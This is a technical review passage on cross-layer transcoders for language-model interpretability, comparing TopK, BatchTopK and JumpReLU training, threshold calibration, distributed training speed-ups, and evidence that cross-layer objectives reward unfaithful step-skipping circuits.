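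Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for JumpReLU CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Both scores are higher than any in the Qwen3 comparison. These results suggest that JumpReLU is suited to CLTs, but they don't show that it is better than Cross-Layer TopK, because the models, prompts and dictionaries differ.

The Qwen3 experiment supports a practical advantage for TopK. TopK reached its intended L0 in one run, while JumpReLU needed repeated runs to find a usable λ and still missed the target by a quarter. This advantage matters when training a CLT takes thousands of GPU-hours, even if a well-tuned JumpReLU could reach the same FVU.

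### The BatchTopK threshold

During training, Cross-Layer BatchTopK performed about as well as Cross-Layer TopK. Its FVU was 0.09 points lower, but the two were measured on different text. A gap appeared only after training, when Zhuo and colleagues replaced the batch selection with thresholds. L0 fell from 360 to 289 and FVU rose to 29.04%.

They estimated a separate threshold for each latent by recording its smallest surviving activation in every batch where it was active, then averaging these values over 1,000 batches. This works for a latent that is active on many tokens in each batch, because its smallest activation is usually close to the cut-off, but it sets the threshold too high for a rare latent. Suppose a latent is active on one token in each of four batches, with activations of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Each is the smallest in its batch, so the threshold is their average, 5, and the latent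 stays inactive on half of the tokens where it was active in training.

This differs from the original procedure, contrary to what Zhuo and colleagues say. Bussmann and colleagues used a single threshold for all latents, which a rare latent can't distort because it depends only on the smallest surviving activation in each whole batch. In the CLT, a batch of 8,192 tokens has about 2.9 million surviving activations, and the smallest score among them is almost exactly the batch's cut-off. That cut-off should vary little between batches of this size, so a single threshold on the scores should keep L0 near 360. Minder and colleagues used a threshold of this kind for their BatchTopK crosscoder.

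The lower L0 explains only part of the rise in FVU. By the scaling relationship, going from 360 to 289 active latents should add about 0.8 points, but FVU rose by 2.1. The other 1.3 points probably come from losing the wrong activations, since separate thresholds remove too many from rare latents and hardly any from frequent ones.

*Cross-Layer Coding*, an open training library by Curt Tigges, also recommends training a CLT with BatchTopK, starting with a K of about 200, and then converting it to JumpReLU. Its documentation also attributes the threshold formula to the BatchTopK paper and applies it to each latent separately. But the library then multiplies all thresholds in each layer by a common factor, which it adjusts until the layer's L0 matches its value before the conversion. Tigges reports that the calibrated CLT often performs better than it did at the end of training.

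This repair would have brought the ByteDance CLT back to an L0 of 360 with the right number of active latents in each layer, but it would not have removed the bias between latents in the same layer. For example, if a frequent latent's threshold is right and a rare latent's is twice as high as it should be, multiplying both by 0.8 makes the frequent latent's threshold too low and leaves the rare latent's too high.

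The comparison is therefore evidence against estimating a separate threshold for each latent, but it provides little evidence about BatchTopK itself. With a single threshold, Cross-Layer BatchTopK might match Cross-Layer TopK or beat it slightly, because it can also give more latents to difficult tokens. The training result suggests that this flexibility helps very little once the layers share a budget. Cross-Layer TopK still has the advantage of needing no threshold, since it selects latents the same way during and after training.

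### Faster training

A fixed number of active latents also simplifies the computation. In a large CLT, the decoder accounts for most of the computation, nearly all of which is multiplication by zero. Zhuo and colleagues split each CLT across many GPUs, dividing the encoder by latent and the decoder by output dimension. Each GPU selects its 360 highest-scoring latents for a token. The true top 360 must be among these, so the GPUs can find the exact cut-off by exchanging a short list of scores. They then exchange only the active latents, and each GPU computes its own part of the output.

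Dividing the decoder by output dimension and reading only the decoder vectors of active latents reduced the time for a training step on 128 GPUs from 1.025 to 0.355 seconds, a speed-up of 2.9 times. The baseline divided both the encoder and the decoder by latent, as Ameisen and colleagues had done. Dividing the decoder by output dimension alone gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, even with ordinary dense multiplication.

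The figure compares ways of computing the same rule, so it doesn't measure the advantage of Cross-Layer TopK over JumpReLU. Ameisen and colleagues had proposed both optimisations for their JumpReLU CLTs but had not implemented them. Draye and colleagues implemented sparse decoding for JumpReLU. Their library monitors L0 during training and switches to the sparse method once that becomes faster, which happens at an L0 of about 100 for a dictionary the size of their Llama CLT.

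With JumpReLU, L0 is high early in training, so sparse decoding doesn't help then. L0 also varies from token to token, so the amount of data that the GPUs exchange isn't known in advance. JumpReLU's straight-through estimator also gives gradients to some inactive latents, and an encoder that processes only active latents would miss those gradients. Ameisen and colleagues thought that leaving them out might not matter, but had not tested this.

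## Does the cross-layer objective reward circuits that skip steps?

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can predict every MLP output correctly and still misdescribe how the model computed it. Suppose an early layer turns A into B and a later layer turns B into C. A faithful circuit has one latent that reads A and writes B, and another that reads B and writes C. But a CLT latent can write to later layers, so a single latent can read A and write both B and C. The circuit then shows C depending directly on A and omits the step from B to C. Lange and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* that the usual training objective favours this shortcut.

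Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged that a CLT may use different mechanisms from the model it replaces. They tested their circuits by pushing the model's activations along a latent's direction and checking whether other latents and the output changed as the circuit predicted. The results mostly agreed. But this check can easily miss a skipped step. If A increases B and B increases C in the model, increasing A raises C, which is also what a circuit with a direct link from A to C predicts. Exposing the error takes an intervention on B, but researchers using the circuit would have no reason to try one because it shows no link from B to C.

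### Why the shortcut can be cheaper

A wide network with one hidden layer can often approximate what a deeper network computes in several steps. The early latents of a CLT and their decoders for all later layers form such a wide, shallow network.

Such an approximation may need many more latents than the original steps did, in which case a sparsity rule should favour the faithful circuit. Lange and colleagues reply that the early latents have to be active anyway to predict their own layer's output, and that writing to further layers adds little to the penalty. Under TopK it adds nothing, and with an L1 penalty on the concatenated norm, writing equally to N layers multiplies the penalty by √N, while N separate latents would multiply it by N. With a tanh penalty, the extra decoder vectors add less than under L1, because the penalty hardly grows once a latent is strongly active.

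The squared error doesn't correct this, since both circuits can make the same predictions. If the shortcut is accurate enough and needs fewer active latents, it has the lower loss.

Anthropic designed cross-layer writing for cases where several layers strengthen the same concept without using one another's results. One latent with several decoder vectors describes these cases well. To distinguish them from two-step computations, Lange and colleagues suggest blocking the earlier layer's output from reaching the later layer. If the later layer still makes its contribution, the layers were working in parallel; otherwise, the circuit should have two steps.

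Attention limits how much a CLT can skip. A latent predicts MLP outputs only for its own token, using that token's vector at one layer, so it can't use information that attention brings to the token in later layers. This should make shortcuts harder in a language model than in a network without attention, such as the one Lange and colleagues used for their main demonstration.

### A network with a known circuit

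They set the weights of a small network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is +1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network has two MLP layers, and its residual stream has a separate dimension for each value. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron:

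i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This is 1 when both XORs are true, which happens on 4 of the 16 possible inputs, and 0 on the rest.

Lange and colleagues trained a JumpReLU CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 inputs, and per-layer transcoders for comparison. Both methods reconstructed the two layers perfectly. But with enough latents and a strong enough sparsity penalty, the CLT never activated a latent in the second layer. Its first-layer latents wrote the value of i directly.

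Only eight of those latents were in use. Four matched the four inputs on which the whole expression is true, and each wrote the intermediate and final values together. The other four each detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the values that depended on it. In the per-layer transcoders, the second layer read only e, f, g and h and was active only when the whole expression was true, like the neuron it replaced.

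The CLT's circuit describes this network incorrectly. The network can no longer write i if we remove the second-layer neuron or cut it off from the first layer's output, but in the CLT's circuit, i doesn't depend on the intermediate values.

Counting active latents gives an idea of how strong the incentive was. Suppose constant offsets supply the correct output when no latent is active. A CLT that copied the five neurons would then have three active latents on each of the 4 true inputs, one on each of the 8 inputs with a single true XOR, and none on the other 4, for an average L0 of 1.25. A lookup table can be sparser, with one latent for each input on which any neuron is active. A latent that adds the four inputs, with signs chosen to match one combination, gets 4 on that combination and at most 2 on any other, so with a threshold of 3 it activates only on that combination. The table would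 need twelve such latents and have an average L0 of 0.75.

The trained CLT had an average of about two active latents, more than either of these solutions. The penalty did matter, because the second layer's latents were inactive only when the penalty was strong enough. But training didn't find the sparsest shortcut, and the shortcut it found was no sparser than a copy of the neurons. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a CLT can skip a step than that sparsity requires it to.

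The CLT also had twice as many latents in each layer as there were inputs, but no dictionary could have a latent for every text a language model might read. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible with realistic inputs, which would force a CLT to represent more of the intermediate steps.

One commenter objected that a single MLP layer can compute this function, so it might not matter that the CLT did it in one step. Lange answered that the original model uses two steps, and that a CLT is meant to show how it solved the task.

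Another commenter proposed testing the CLT on inputs other than +1 and −1. For example, if a and c are 1 and b and d are −0.6, then e and g are 0.6 and i is 0.2. The matching lookup latent gets a sum of 3.2, above its threshold. If a sum of 4 produces an output of 1, this latent writes 0.8 instead of 0.2. A per-layer transcoder could fail too, because the second layer's four inputs add up to 1.2 and the transcoder was trained only on totals of 0, 1 and 2. Lange found the proposal interesting but considers faithfulness a stronger requirement than correct behaviour on new inputs, since two different methods of multiplication can agree on every pair of numbers. The test is still easy to run and would show whether the missing step leads to wrong predictions.

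### Do early latents do most of the work in language models?

If a CLT uses early latents in place of later ones, it should have more active latents in early layers than per-layer transcoders do. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, using JumpReLU, 10,000 latents per layer, 100 million training tokens and an average of about 12 to 15 active latents per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout, even though the researchers trained them jointly with one summed loss. The difference therefore comes from cross-layer writing, not from the activations themselves.

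This result doesn't distinguish shortcuts from legitimate uses, because both shift active latents towards the early layers. For example, a concept that appears in the first layer and persists through the next ten needs only one CLT latent. Lange and colleagues concede that shortcuts and legitimate uses can look identical.

The pattern is also weaker in a larger model. On Qwen3-8B, the number of active latents peaked in the middle layers under both Cross-Layer TopK and JumpReLU. Zhuo and colleagues nevertheless consider the unexpectedly high number in layer 3 consistent with the argument that extra decoders count little toward sparsity. The middle peak rules out a collapse of the whole computation into the first few layers, but a latent in layer 16 could still skip steps between there and layer 36. Zhuo and colleagues trained only CLTs on Qwen3, so it lacks the baseline available for GPT-2,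 per-layer transcoders with one pooled budget. The reason for the difference between the two models is unclear, because GPT-2 small is also much shallower and its CLT had about one thirtieth as much training data.

Decoder lengths confirm that latents write to many layers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examined two open CLTs, one with ReLU for Gemma 2 2B and one with JumpReLU for Llama 3.2 1B, and measured the share of each latent's squared decoder length that goes to later layers. The share was generally above 0.8 for latents that don't resemble an MLP neuron, so these latents write mainly to later layers. For comparison, a latent with eight decoder vectors of equal length would have a share of 0.875.

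In late layers, a group of latents with encoders close to a single neuron's had a share of around 0.5. A neuron writes only to its own layer's output, so the other half must predict how later MLPs respond when that neuron is active. Those responses could be parallel contributions to the same concept or separate steps that the CLT has combined into one latent, and decoder lengths can't distinguish between the two.

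### Attribution in Gemma 2 2B

Lange and colleagues also compared attribution graphs from an open CLT for Gemma 2 2B with graphs from the Gemma Scope transcoders. They used memorised passages, hand-written prompts and ordinary sentences from the internet (60 prompts according to the text, 45 according to the plot's caption). For each layer, they calculated the share of all positive contributions to the top prediction that came from latents up to that layer. With the transcoders, this share grew roughly in proportion to depth. With the CLT, nearly all the positive contributions came from the first two layers.

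Some of this contrast follows from how the graphs work. A connection from a CLT latent combines the effects of everything the latent writes across all layers, and the calculation assigns the total to the layer where the latent reads. If a concept persists through ten layers, the calculation divides its effect among ten per-layer transcoder latents but assigns all of it to a single CLT latent at the earliest layer. Still, it would be surprising if nearly everything that mattered in a 26-layer model were already present after two layers.

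The two sets of dictionaries also came from different teams with different training methods, so this comparison is less controlled than the one on GPT-2. According to sjgerstner's *Variation of average L0 across layers*, the sparsest available Gemma Scope transcoder for each layer has an L0 of 49 to 95 in the first 11 layers and 5 to 41 in the rest. If Lange and colleagues used these versions, the imbalance should have shifted the transcoders' attribution towards early layers too, reducing the contrast with the CLT.

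### Two explanations of a memorised licence

The most concrete case is Gemma 2 2B's completion of the MIT software licence, which it has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The per-layer transcoders have two relevant groups of latents in late layers. One promotes forms of the word, such as "sell", "sold" and "sale". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. Together they make "sell" almost certain.

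Lange and colleagues found that the verb latents were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Steering the model against these latents changed its prediction in the licence from "sell" to "selling". In an invented licence, the same steering produced words such as "publishing" and "printing".

The researchers found no counterpart to these latents in the CLT. Its graph had a latent for saying "sell" and another for the commas in the list, but both connected mainly to latents in the first two layers that identified individual tokens or were always active. The CLT therefore suggests that the model looks up a memorised sequence, whereas the per-layer transcoders suggest that it applies general grammar and adds a small correction for the licence.

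The steering result favours the second explanation, because a direction missing from the CLT's circuit affects the model's output on this prompt. It doesn't show that the model normally reaches "sell" by that route, since adding a direction related to verb tense could change the verb even if it doesn't. The CLT might also have missed these latents for an ordinary reason, such as a dictionary that was too small. A commenter also questioned relying on one case, and Lange replied that more case studies were under way.

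One of Lange's own observations doesn't fit the theory well. He reports that CLTs fail on memorised sequences, although a lookup table should make these the simplest case. He had no explanation for this.

### Per-layer transcoders can be wrong too

These comparisons treat per-layer transcoders as the more reliable guide, with some reason. Olah (2025) points out in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that a per-layer transcoder replaces the model one step at a time. Each transcoder starts from the model's true activations and has to predict the output of one MLP, which limits how far its mechanism can diverge from the model's. A CLT latent in layer 1 has to predict the output of layer 20 with the same single threshold, although the model had 20 MLPs to compute it.

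But the limit doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit. Olah trained transcoders on a layer that computes the absolute value of each input separately. Most training inputs were random, but 5% were the same vector, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. A faithful transcoder has three active latents on this vector, one for each nonzero position. The trained transcoder learned a single latent for the entire vector and adjusted the other three to stay inactive on it. This reduces the number of active latents from three to one, but the original layer has no mechanism specific to that vector.

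The sparsity penalty was a tanh function, and these memorising latents became more common as either the penalty or the amount of repetition increased. So a sparsity penalty can reward an unfaithful latent even when the latent has only one decoder vector, and there are more ways for this to happen when latents write to several layers.

A transcoder trained on text that repeats the MIT licence could go wrong in the same way. In that case, though, the per-layer transcoders produced the explanation with less memorisation, and the verb latents worked on new text. Olah's example would not lead us to expect either result if the per-layer transcoders were the ones at fault.

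Agreement with the model's outputs can't show which architecture is right. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) trained both types of transcoder with the same TopK rule on an image model. The model's classifications were very similar whichever type replaced the MLPs. With both types, replacing only late layers did little harm, but replacing all layers for all tokens degraded the classifications. The replacement score from attribution graphs can't show which architecture is right either, because shorter paths raise the score.

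### Would a penalty on each layer help?

Lange and colleagues think returning to the summed norm is the most promising fix, but they had not trained a CLT with it. Whether it works depends on the rest of the penalty. The table below compares the faithful circuit from A to B to C, which has two latents, with the shortcut, which has one latent that writes to both layers. All activations and decoder vectors have size 1, the tanh constant is 4, and the values are rounded.

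| Rule | Faithful circuit | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| TopK (active latents used) | 2 | 1 |
| L1, concatenated norm | 2λ | 1.41λ |
| L1, summed norm | 2λ | 2λ |
| tanh, concatenated norm | 2λ | λ |
| tanh, summed norm | 2λ | λ |
| a separate tanh for each layer | 2λ | 2λ |

The summed norm removes the shortcut's advantage under an L1 penalty but also brings back shrinkage. It has almost no effect for a strongly active latent under a tanh penalty.

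This may explain the result of the only reported trial. One researcher put summed norms into the penalty while training CLTs for Qwen 3 models and saw little difference in how L0 varied between layers. Decoder lengths varied more than before, and so did the effective size of the activations, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set. The experiment was brief and measured only the spread of L0, so it doesn't show whether the circuits became more faithful. The researcher suggested adding a separate penalty on decoder lengths.

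Applying the tanh to each layer's decoder vector and then adding the results should work better in principle, because a latent that writes strongly to ten layers would be penalised about ten times. No one seems to have tested this version. It would also penalise latents that represent persistent concepts, which are the reason for using a CLT. And it would only make the penalties equal, so a shortcut that needs no extra latents would still save a place in the dictionary.

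TopK has no sparsity penalty to change, so its budget would have to count each layer a latent writes to. Replacing the concatenated norm with the summed norm in Cross-Layer TopK's scores would make the problem worse, because latents that write to many layers would rank higher.

Lange and colleagues also suggest limiting how many layers ahead a latent can write. In an 80-layer model, a full CLT has 3,240 decoder matrices. If each latent could write only to its own layer and the next five, there would be 465, so training would also take much less compute. The limit would rule out the longest jumps under any sparsity rule, though a latent could still skip steps within its window, and a concept that persisted for longer would need several latents. They also mention penalizing uneven L0, but warn that this could force latents into layers that do very little.

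As a remedy, Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the MLP's slopes as well as its outputs. The slopes show how each output would change if each input changed slightly, and comparing them along random directions keeps the computation manageable. In the absolute-value example, this removed the memorising latent, though some other latents remained slightly distorted. Olah doesn't recommend an exact match, because superposition should add small slopes that don't correspond to any real mechanism.

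The same comparison would detect the skipped step in the XOR network. On a true input, raising e by a small amount raises i by the same amount, so the slope is 1. The CLT has no active latent in the second layer, so its prediction of i doesn't change with that layer's input, and its slope is 0. But an MLP always computes its output from its own layer's input, even when it is only strengthening a concept from earlier layers. A strict slope penalty would therefore discourage all cross-layer writing and push the CLT towards a set of per-layer transcoders.
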